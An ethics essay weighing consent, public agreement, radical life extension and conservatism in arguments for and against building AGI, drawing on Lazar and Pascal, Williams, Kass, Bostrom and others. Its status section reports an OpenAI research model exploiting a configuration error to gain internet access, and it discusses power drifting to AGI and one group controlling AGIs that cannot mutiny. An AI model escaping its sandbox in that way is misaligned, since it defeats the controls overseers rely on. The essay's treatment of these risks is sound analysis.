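# Whether ordinary people's wishes about daily life and longer life count against building AGI

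## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, design a drug trial and draft a contract, each about as well as a competent professional. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at such work, so that one system would do better biology than a drug company's whole research staff. Whether anyone should build either is an ethical question as well as a technical one, and the answer depends largely on what ordinary people want from their lives and what would be good for them. Many people want a good ordinary life with no radical technological change, and some writers conclude that AGI should come slowly or never. Others reply that going without AGI would also harm people, because advanced AI might cure diseases and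 end ageing.

People often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described AGI as a "broad human or superhuman level of capability", which covers both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to define either term, since his argument doesn't depend on where the line between them falls. The line does matter for ordinary people's wishes, because the hope of ending ageing rests mostly on superintelligence, and a person could welcome an AI accountant while wanting nobody to build anything more capable.

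The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. His first worry about AI is that it will take jobs, including his own, and he can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says. Kelly Opp, who is 62 and lives in Albuquerque, fears that people will overuse AI and lose personal connections, although the speed of its progress doesn't bother her. Neither asks for a ban on AGI, and it would be wrong to count them as opponents of it. But a more determined objector, who is content with life as it is and doesn't want the upheaval, has the same things in mind: a job, other people's company and some say in what happens.

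Now suppose a woman of about the same age has a cancer that no present treatment will stop. If AI would have led to a cure in three years, and the world chooses to wait six, she dies because of the wait. Patients already die shortly before a cure arrives. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. (Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and in the essay he calls for slowing AI down.) His father's death shows that the date of a cure can decide whether someone lives, though it is no evidence that AI will cure anything.

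Each of these people may have interests on both sides. The contented person will fall ill one day, and by Bostrom's count disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, most of whom presumably never asked for a technological revolution either. The woman with cancer may have children, and a superintelligence might kill them along with everyone else. Writers can therefore cite the same ordinary people in support of restraint, because they wish to be left alone, or of haste, because they have an interest in not dying.

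Each appeal can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who wants to be left alone might get that in a world with AGI, if it brought better medicines and the rest of life went on much as before (whether it would is disputed). And an interest in not dying counts against AGI to the extent that AGI might kill people. Getting from "ordinary people's concerns" to a policy requires some view of the dangers and benefits, and of what to do when a person's wishes and interests conflict.

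### Wishes, interests and lengths of life

A person's preferences are what they want, and these can differ from their welfare, which is how well their life goes. For example, a smoker may want the next cigarette and be worse off for having it.

A person's stated preference, what he says he wants when asked, can differ from his informed preference, what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Suppose a patient refuses an operation because he wrongly believes the surgeon will use no anaesthetic. His stated preference is not to have the operation, but his informed preference may well be to have it. The surgeon can correct his mistake by telling him about the anaesthetic. Informed preferences about AGI are harder to establish because nobody yet knows many of the facts that an informed person would need, and anyone who claims to know what the public would want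 on reflection is partly guessing.

Radical life extension is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing, so that people live far longer than they do now. It could give a woman of 90 the body of a 25-year-old, but she could still die in a traffic accident. "Immortality" in this debate means freedom from ageing, not from every cause of death.

How long such people would live depends on their mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. If the hazard is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, just as a player with one chance in six of throwing a six needs six throws on average to get one. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of roughly 0.0007. If medicine held everyone at that level for good, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom uses, though half of those people would die before year 1,000. Nobody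 lives nearly that long now because actual hazards climb steeply with age.

Years also differ in quality. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life weighted by its quality. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 come to six QALYs, the same as six years in full health. The total therefore depends heavily on who sets the weights. One of the values Bostrom tries makes life after AGI twice as good as life now, but a person who is happy with an ordinary life may not accept that it lacks so much.

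The risk to set against the possible gain is the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone or, more generally, the expected share of people it kills. It is 5% if there is a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies, or a one-in-ten chance that half of all people die. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but only the first could leave no survivors. Launching such a system would also be risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm they did not choose, as a driver does by speeding through a village.

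How much humanity's survival matters depends on whose lives count. People who hold a person-affecting view judge an act by what it does for people who exist, not by how many people it brings into existence. People who hold an impersonal view also count the welfare of possible future people. If AGI were delayed by a hundred years to make it much safer, almost everyone now alive would die before the delay ended. They would escape AGI's dangers but miss its medical benefits, and the added safety would do nothing for them. On an impersonal view, that safety could be the main reason to wait, because everyone born afterwards would depend on it.

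### Where AI development stands at the end of 2026

AI systems can now do original work at the top of at least some intellectual fields. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the groups behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library certified it a day after its release (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is far too long for any human to check, so confidence in it rests on software (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Amodei maintains that current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly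 twice as fast with AI's help (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei has been asking for a slower pace since September, and on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

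### The options from a ban to full speed

There are at least five options for AGI, though writers on both sides tend to argue as if the only choices were to build it or not. These options would have very different effects on the contented person and the woman with cancer.

The most restrictive option is never to build AGI. Hardly anyone in the industry wants that outright, but its leaders accept it on certain conditions. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace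 the Frontier, Part 2*, promises that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Each company would presumably judge for itself whether its condition had been met, at least until some outside body had the power to do so.

A long ban on AGI differs from a permanent one, though the two are easy to confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A hundred-year ban would be no different from a permanent one for someone who is 58 now, but it would still let later generations have whatever AGI offers.

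A short pause is a deliberate stop of weeks, months or a few years, usually to let work on safety catch up. OpenAI's stop in September lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and Anthropic's delay is to last at least six weeks. Each involves only one company. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A lone pause may therefore affect who reaches AGI first more than when anyone reaches it. It probably does the woman with cancer little or no harm, though she could lose a great deal if every developer stopped for five years.

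Developers could also build AGI quickly and pause only before deployment, while they test and secure the finished system. Bostrom calls this course "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and his model favours it under many assumptions. If UNN is right, Anthropic has taken steps in this direction by postponing the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspending public releases of new ones. But a rule against public release would not have stopped the OpenAI research model that reached the internet in September. Delaying deployment would protect a truck driver's job while the delay lasted. It would do much less for someone who fears that people will lose control of the system, since that could happen inside the laboratory.

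Full speed means building and releasing AGI as soon as possible. A person with only months to live has the most to gain from this, if AGI leads to cures in time and its release doesn't go wrong.

Much of what the companies now propose falls between a pause and full speed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can make it safe. He wants a slower pace instead. One of his measures is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, before the company uses it in research on making later models more capable. UNN reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints, Altman asks for a limit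 on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew. This limit has no timetable, so if the confidence never came, it would amount to a permanent ban on any AI above it.

So the 64% of Americans who said AI is developing "too fast", in a survey the Los Angeles Times reported, rejected full speed but left every other option open. Conversely, the objection that people would die because of a delay is serious against a hundred-year ban but has very little force against an 11-day pause.

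## The case that AGI needs public agreement it does not have

The contented person and the woman with cancer want different things from AI, but they could make the same complaint, which is that nobody asked them. Some writers rest a whole case against AGI on this. The case doesn't require AGI to be bad for people, so it can appeal to someone who hopes for new medicines as well as to someone who dreads the upheaval. It has three premises:

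1. AGI would change everyone's life, and nobody could undo the change.
2. A change of that kind needs the agreement of the people who will live with it.
3. A few companies are making the change without asking for agreement.

The conclusion is that the companies should stop until agreement exists.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the change requires public agreement. AI companies predict that AGI will transform society, and none claims to have held a vote on it. But people change one another's lives all the time without permission. A supermarket that opens outside a village may put the village shop out of business, and most people think the shopkeeper has no right to forbid it. Defenders of the argument have to explain why AGI is different, and they mostly point to how large and permanent the change would be. Someone who expects AGI to be just another useful office technology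 can therefore reasonably deny that building it requires anyone's permission.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't yet follow. People whom nobody has asked about AGI have neither agreed to it nor refused it, so it isn't obvious why companies should treat their silence as a no. The natural answer is that waiting keeps both choices open, since people can still build AGI later but may be unable to undo it once they have. That seems right for a pause of a year or two, but it is less convincing for a very long wait, because people who die in the meantime permanently lose their choice.

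### The demand for a democratic decision

In 2023 Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, wrote that a handful of chief executives had decided on everyone's behalf that AGI should exist, and that public debate had moved straight on to how to control it. She reported a poll in which most American voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told her it was strange that people call for care with AGI when they could say "this is not on the table". Schwarz thinks power is already so concentrated that the public has no way to suggest collectively that nobody should pursue AGI.

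Schwarz argues that if a company's stated aim is to change everything about society, then its aim is political and should trigger "some level of democratic input and oversight". This is a weaker demand than public agreement, because a parliament could hold hearings and send inspectors into the laboratories while work on AGI carried on. Samuel leans towards the stronger demand, and quotes the Roman proverb that what touches all should be decided by all. She also found some unease inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had asked in his newsletter how much permission AI developers need from society "before irrevocably changing society". By writing "irrevocably", he more or less grants the premise that the change would be permanent.

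Lazar and Pascal (2023) make the fullest case for requiring public agreement in *AGI and Democracy*, a paper for Harvard's Ash Center. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal was a domestic policy adviser in the Biden White House. (The paper's cover gives March 2023, but the text looks back on the whole of that year, and their *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, published in February 2024, has nearly the same opening.) In a democracy, they write, people stand as equals and govern together, at least through their representatives. They argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that it isn't inevitable, as the halt to human cloning suggests. Building it is therefore a choice, and at present a few people at very few companies are making it, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic".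 They say the public debate has dealt only with guardrails, and they also want a "democratic greenlight", a decision by the public on whether to build AGI at all.

The need for public agreement is not self-evident, because democracies leave many large decisions in private hands, and nobody voted on the smartphone. Later in their paper, Lazar and Pascal give a better reason for treating AGI differently. If AGI is better than most people at every intellectual task, it will probably be better at governing too. People will then be tempted to let it run their workplaces, schools and government agencies, then to let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually to let it set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal describe this as an absent-minded walk down a primrose path, in which nobody seizes power. They doubt that human supervisors would stop it, since decades of research on automation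 suggest that people do badly when they have to step in at critical moments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could give states overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or strengthen private groups until states lose their legitimacy. Unlike the smartphone, AGI might threaten the institutions through which people could later decide to restrict it, which is a reason to consult the public while those institutions still work.

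A vote in favour of AGI wouldn't settle the matter for Lazar and Pascal, because the voters might be giving up their power to reverse the decision. Democratic institutions run by people would still have to keep real control of the system. They think the only reliably democratic route to AGI would probably need a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones, working purely in the public interest.

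### Input, control and authority

AI companies sometimes consult the public. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, convened around 1,000 Americans to help update the "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* likens this to market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers and never asks whether the system should exist. Lazar and Pascal argue more generally that democratic inputs differ from democratic control, because whoever accepts the inputs has already decided which questions are open. They expect investors' interests to determine those questions, whatever the company's legal structure, because tens of billions of dollars have been invested.

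In 2016 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, because in other people's place he would wonder why its founders got to decide what happened to him. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, points out that no such board exists and calls the whole enterprise tyranny. Amodei told CBS this September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" of the technology by democratically elected governments, though he thought it would take years to arrange. That is a serious offer to share control over AGI, but his company is already trying to build it.

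Torres also claims that the public, given a vote, would probably end AI development altogether. The evidence is that people dislike much of what AI has brought them and feel more concerned than excited about it. But people can worry about AI and still want it to continue under better rules, so Torres's prediction goes well beyond what the surveys show.

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, discusses the power that digital systems such as social networks and search engines have over how people deal with one another. He argues that those who hold this power use it properly if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. The same three tests fit an AI laboratory. Curing cancer is a justified end, and a laboratory might follow very careful procedures, but neither establishes that it has the authority to remake other people's lives. Its investors and customers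 can authorise it to make and sell products, but it is much harder to see how they could authorise it to act for a farmer who is neither.

There is little doubt that a few people hold this power. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), says "basically six people" are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. He adds that the leaders of the top laboratories believe in an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies. Those odds oversimplify the leaders' views. Torres attributes a figure of 25% to Amodei and 20% to Elon Musk, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the risk only "definitely non-zero". But Harris's complaint about consent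 would stand even if the true figure were 5%.

President Trump, however, has a democratic mandate and has had a say. He opposes a slowdown, and on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. A defender of the companies could say that this is how a representative democracy gives permission. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The accord governs how companies manage AI, and no legislature has voted on whether they should build AGI.

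American voters also can't agree on behalf of everyone else. Samuel cites the debate about sending messages to extraterrestrials, in which the anthropologist Kathryn Denning asked why her own view should count for more than a small Namibian girl's when both have exactly the same amount at stake. Asking the whole world would be extremely difficult. Just over a quarter of humanity now lives in democracies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, so even if every government signed a treaty, most of the world's people couldn't vote out the rulers who had agreed to it for them.

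### Deploying AGI as an act of aggression

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a spring 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the argument further than Samuel or Lazar and Pascal do. It claims that an ordinary person could rightly regard the launch of AGI as a hostile act, even if the system were "aligned", which here means that it does what its makers want.

The post begins with the danger that AGI won't be safe. It argues that people are free to stake their own lives on a bet that could make them a fortune, but need a very good excuse for staking other people's. Imposing the bet on others would harm them even if it paid off and they gained too. The writer compares this to a stranger drugging a short-sighted person and performing laser surgery on their eyes. The victim would have grounds for complaint even if they woke up with perfect sight, because the stranger took away their choice,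 which is a harm in itself. The writer accepts that other considerations could outweigh this harm, and that launching AGI might be a necessary evil if the odds of extinction were low enough and the benefits spectacular enough.

The second half of the post explains why the benefits may fall short of that. An aligned AGI would use immense power to advance its creator's values, whatever they were. The creator might be an authoritarian state, a company seeking profit, or an ideologue who is sure he knows what is best for everyone. A well-meaning creator could still have blind spots. The result would be clearly good only if the creator found rules that satisfied nearly everybody, which the writer thinks is the least likely case.

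The writer then offers a thought experiment. You have an aligned AGI and a red button that will launch it. Before you may press the button, each of the world's eight billion people must walk past you, one at a time. Each hears a calm account of what the button will do and receives a gun with which to stop you, without facing any consequences. The writer guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person, since many people would oppose an end to work, and many would oppose an end to death.

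The thought experiment is too strict a test of whether a change is legitimate, because it gives everyone a veto with no penalty for using it. Hardly any large reform would survive that. Somebody in the queue would surely have shot the person about to give women the vote. If AGI needs agreement, it can't be everyone's, so anyone making this argument has to say whose agreement is enough. The experiment works better as a prediction of conflict. A state with nuclear weapons might attack rather than let a rival's values govern the world, whether or not its fears were reasonable.

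The prediction depends on how AGI arrives. The writer later told readers that the post was mostly about a very rapid advance in which one developer takes everything. If several developers reached AGI at about the same time and none could impose its values on the rest, there would be much less reason to fear conquest, though the complaint about the bet would remain. Another reader made the same accusation against people who would block an end to ageing, arguing that they are the aggressors because nobody chooses to die of old age. This is unfair to someone who merely declines to help build AGI, but it has some force against someone who would stop others from building it.

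The post recommends specialised AI tools that help people with their work and leave them to choose their own goals. That would keep systems like those that predict protein shapes, which already help with drug research.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, turned this argument into a formal demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep the system under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus alone would therefore not end the prohibition, and neither would a lack of public opposition.

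More than 32,000 people had signed the statement soon after it appeared. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made today's AI possible, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American right. Their signatures are evidence that the demand has support across party lines in the United States, but they don't show what most people in the world would accept.

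The statement covers only superintelligence, so it would not prohibit an AI accountant. One signer thought this limit was a mistake, arguing that anyone who had a true AGI could get superintelligence by adding hardware to run it faster or in many copies. If he is right, a prohibition on superintelligence alone would come too late, and the public would need to decide about AGI first.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, had a more practical objection. He didn't see how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasts until somebody shows superintelligence to be safe, and he feared that enforcing such a ban worldwide would take a global body with dangerous powers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into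 practice.

Tegmark's reply is reasonable for a campaign in its early stages, but once a prohibition was in force, someone would have to judge when the public had bought in. The statement doesn't say whether that would take a majority of Americans, a majority in every country or something else. Whoever made the judgement would hold much of the power that the signers want to take from the companies.

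### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to AGI

On one view, people have already agreed to building AGI by choosing to use AI products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch.

In a second essay, from late 2024, Samuel gives three replies. Consent ordinarily means informed consent, and few users know the systems' downsides, such as their energy use. Some users also feel they have little choice. Samuel says she would not be on the social network X if her work as a journalist didn't seem to require it. Finally, using an AI product doesn't amount to agreeing to the larger project of building AGI.

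The last of these weakens the objection most. The first two would also cast doubt on people's consent to cars and mobile phones, which most of us accept as good enough. But someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list has agreed, at most, to a chatbot. Her subscription may help pay for research on AGI, but that doesn't mean she approves of it, just as buying petrol doesn't mean approving of everything the oil company does next. Daly makes a related point about algorithms that select the news, which let readers choose among the stories on the screen but give them no influence over how those stories got there.

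AGI would also affect people who do not use it. People who dislike a product can normally go without it, and the seller learns something from their refusal. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) complains that people inside the systems AI firms are building have "no exit and no voice". AGI would be an extreme case, since even a person who had never touched a computer would live in a world it had changed, or die if it went wrong. The popularity of AI products does show that many people want useful tools, and anyone who claims that the public rejects AI as a whole has to account for that popularity.

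### Past inventions and the case of industrialisation

Nobody asked the public about the printing press or the telegraph either, and few people now wish that somebody had. Voters might have rejected them, because they couldn't have known what they would be giving up.

Samuel answers that consulting large populations was hardly possible before mass communications, and that those inventions, whatever harm they did, didn't threaten to wipe out humanity. Where a technology did pose such a threat, governments tried to agree on limits. She cites the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which barred states from keeping nuclear weapons in space before any had done so. On the public's ignorance, she quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. He wouldn't take policy details from voters, but he thinks they are the right people to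 ask which direction society should take.

Samuel's examples support a narrower conclusion than the one she wants. Governments negotiated those treaties, almost always without a referendum. They are good precedents for restricting a dangerous technology early, but poor ones for requiring the public's permission before anyone builds it. Her answer also relies on the danger of extinction. If researchers could show that AGI was safe, she would have to argue that even a safe transformation needs consent, and the printing press is a fairly strong counterexample to that.

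A reader of the LessWrong post took this point further, writing that the basic argument seems to apply to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. Factories and railways overturned the lives of millions who had no say, so by the post's reasoning they too were acts of aggression. He granted that this description might be accurate in some sense, but suspected that acting on it would have done more harm than good, because technological progress has improved human life so much. He values a society in which people may build and sell what they like within the law. He also doubted that one company's values would prevail, since customers would prefer to buy an AGI that did what they wanted.

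There are two ways to answer him. One is to accept the comparison, as another reader did, who was tempted to say that slower and more deliberate change would have been better in the past too, because industrialisation turned out well partly by luck. Somebody might, for instance, have discovered an easy way for a small group to destroy the world. The other is to find a difference. The post's writer argues that earlier machines made people more powerful but left them needing one another, since soldiers with rifles can still mutiny. Whoever commanded an army of aligned AGIs would need nobody's cooperation, because that army couldn't mutiny. This seems to me the better answer, though it is strongest if one group gets far ahead.

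The reader who raised industrialisation also wants AGI to come more slowly, but for reasons that have little to do with consent. He argues that if AI advances very fast, the world gains little from speeding it up further, because the benefits arrive only months or years sooner, while laws and institutions have less time to adapt. He thinks small improvements in governance could easily justify a six-month delay, but a ten-year delay would need the prospect of catastrophic or irreversible harm to justify it.

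## The case for keeping human life much as it is

Some people object to AGI because they think the promised world would be a worse place for human beings to live. A vote in favour of AGI would answer the complaint that the public was never asked, and better engineering might remove the danger, but this objection would remain even if AGI were perfectly safe and did everything its makers hope. It rests on the claims that a much longer life may not be good for the person who lives it, and that existing ways of life deserve to survive even when something better could replace them. A person can accept either claim without the other, as would a farmer who wanted to live to 300 and spend every year of it farming as his grandparents did.

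### Whether a life can go on too long

The best-known argument against endless life comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in a 1973 essay on *The Makropulos Case*, a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, drank an elixir at 42 that stopped her ageing for 300 years. She could take it again and live another 300, but nothing interests her any more, so she refuses it and dies.

Williams begins by distinguishing desires that assume we will be alive from those that give us a reason to stay alive, which he calls categorical. A woman might want a warm coat because she expects to be alive next winter, whereas wanting to finish a symphony or see her children grow up gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams thinks death is usually bad for people as long as they have categorical desires, so he isn't recommending that anyone die early.

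This woman has reason to want an endless life only if the person living it is her and the life suits the aims she has now. Williams argues that no endless life can meet both conditions. If her character stays the same, she will care about a limited range of things, and after enough centuries everything that could matter to someone like her will already have happened. Her categorical desires will then run out, and so will her reasons to go on. If her character changes so that she always finds something new to care about, somebody with her name may eventually delight in things that don't interest her today and be indifferent to everyone she loves. Williams doubts that she has any reason now to want that person's future for herself.

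If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, roughly four in five people would live another 300 years, as Makropulos did.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer has been answering Williams since 1994. He objects that Williams treats all pleasures as if they exhausted themselves. Some do, since a man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights has no reason to climb it again. But people return to good food, music and sex after an interval and enjoy them about as much as before. These pleasures would grow dull if somebody had them all day long, so an immortal would have to space them out, as the rest of us do. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish several kinds of boredom and several kinds of immortality, and argue that on various readings of both words an immortal needn't be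 bored. They also distinguish desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a biscuit. Desires about other people seem unlikely to run out while there are people to care about.

Williams also sets a very high standard by requiring an endless life to contain something that would make boredom unthinkable. As Burley (2009) recounts, Fischer replies that nobody asks this of an ordinary life, which can be well worth living despite some dull stretches. A defender of Williams can answer that the problem is a life with nothing left to offer, rather than one with dull stretches. Someone who has seen a film a hundred times may be right to think it has nothing left to offer her, and she might come to think the same of life.

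1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes two further replies. Some categorical desires may be inexhaustible, such as a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works or the desire to cultivate love and friendship. People might also forget that they had satisfied their desires and so come to want the same things again. Forgetting seems a poor remedy, because the more of her past a woman forgets, the closer she comes to being Williams's stranger with her name.

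Fischer points out that we accept large changes in a person's character within a normal life if they come about in the right way. A woman of 70 may share few aims with the girl she was at 15. Bostrom and Ord (2006) make a similar point in *The Reversal Test*, a paper about raising human intelligence, where they note that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison is convincing for one lifetime of change but less so for fifteen in a row. Even if each change is welcome, the original person might take no interest in the person she eventually becomes. But it still isn't clear what she would have lost, since she would have lived as herself for at least as long as people do now, and then slowly turned into someone else instead of dying.

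The philosopher Gorman thinks the best version of Williams's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a few people with unusual minds might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is plausible, but it matters much less if people can change their minds. People could still die under radical life extension, and anyone who had had enough could presumably stop the treatment and age as people do now. Makropulos did much the same. Her story is a better argument against being unable to die than against being able to choose a longer life, and nothing in it suggests that eighty years is the right length for a life.

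### Kass on the benefits of a limit

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, doubts that even twenty more years of life would do us much good. He gives his reasons in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000. (*L'chaim*, "to life", is a Jewish toast.) He sees no virtue in the death of a child or a young adult, and he wishes that no more of his loved ones would die. But he defends the built-in limit on human life, which he calls a blessing for every individual, "whether he knows it or not".

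Kass thinks the limit on our lifespan keeps us interested. He asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, and what someone would do for fifteen years after 25 years running Microsoft. He thinks the limit also makes people serious, because those who know their time is short try to do something worthwhile with it, whereas Homer's gods live forever and lead rather frivolous lives. He suspects that we love beautiful things and one another more deeply because neither will last. He also thinks only mortals can be noble, since nobility involves rising above the wish to survive.

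This last argument doesn't apply to people who have merely stopped ageing. They could still drown while saving a child, and they would be giving up far more than we do. The tennis example is also weak, because the extra games could be less fun and still be fun. The argument about seriousness is better, because a man who can start medical school at 40 or at 400 may never start. But people would still face many deadlines other than death. A daughter is six for only one year, and a rival may publish first. Kass himself says that the desire for understanding and the best friendships may not need such a spur, though he considers them rare exceptions.

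Kass has another argument that doesn't depend on how long-lived people would feel about their own lives. He says that as people gain experience, most of them stop seeing the world with fresh eyes and their nobler ambitions fade, however healthy they are. In his view, hope and boldness return with the young, who need their elders to make way for them, and the wish to stay young forever is "in principle hostile to children". It helps his case that longer lives would mean fewer births in a population of constant size, where the yearly birth rate is one divided by life expectancy. At today's global life expectancy of about 73 years, that is roughly 14 births a year for every thousand people. At 1,400 years it is 0.7, so there would be about a twentieth as many children. A growing population could have more, for as long as it had room. Kass also mentions the worry that very old people would keep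 the good jobs and the positions of authority, which could leave many others worse off for most of their lives.

This seems the most serious of Kass's arguments, because each person could be right to want a longer life and yet together they could produce a world with few children. How bad that would be depends partly on whether experience alone makes people jaded. Kass thinks it does, but everyone he could have observed was also aging physically as they gained experience.

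He also warns that humanity couldn't try out the end of ageing and then go back if it disliked the results. One person could give up the treatment, but a government that took it away from everyone would be condemning them to death, so the decision would probably be permanent in practice.

### The view that seventy years are enough

Kass looks for a principle for deciding how many extra years are reasonable and doesn't find one. Others believe that about seventy years are enough to fill a life, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying well before seventy is bad, but living far beyond it makes nobody much better off. Bostrom distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that people who die young miss out on their fair share of years and should therefore have priority for treatment. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably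 rise to match, but on the full cup view about seventy years would still be enough.

Anyone who accepts the full cup view has a strong reason to wait until AGI is very safe. If AGI carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, a woman of 30 who would otherwise live to 70 would lose two of her forty remaining years on average. She would gain no additional years that count, though the years she has might be better. A man of 75 has few valuable years to lose or gain. So if society gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, it should side with the young, who haven't had their seventy years yet. Bostrom accepts that the best date for AGI would then be significantly later.

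But Bostrom rejects the view itself, because he thinks it confuses age with the illnesses of age. Old people today often have several diseases at once, along with pain, loneliness and bleak prospects, so more years like that may understandably have limited appeal. A healthy woman of 90 with healthy friends would be in a different position, and it is hard to see why her age alone should make another year worthless. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

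The patients were ill and still wanted nearly all of the time they had, which counts against the view that years after seventy add little. But we can't infer from their answers whether they would have wanted centuries. Kass could also say that wanting more life doesn't make it good for you. He expects healthy old people to cling to life even harder than sick ones do, and he quotes Montaigne, who noticed that illness made him less attached to living. Still, anyone who thinks the extra years would be worthless to the person living them, even without illness or boredom, has to explain why.

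### Cohen's defence of existing things

Someone who would gladly live to 300 may still dislike what AGI would do to the rest of life. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen offers an argument that supports her, though he wasn't writing about AI. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when people could replace it with something of greater value.

Cohen opens with his attachment to his Oxford college, All Souls (discussed in Zeteo's *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*, 2013). Suppose, to use an example that isn't Cohen's, that a donor offered to close All Souls and use the money to found a slightly better college. If all that matters is how much good scholarship the world contains, the fellows should accept. Cohen thinks people who reason this way treat valuable things as dispensable, as if a thing mattered only for the amount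 of value in it. On his view, the fellows have a reason to refuse, because this particular college exists and is worth having.

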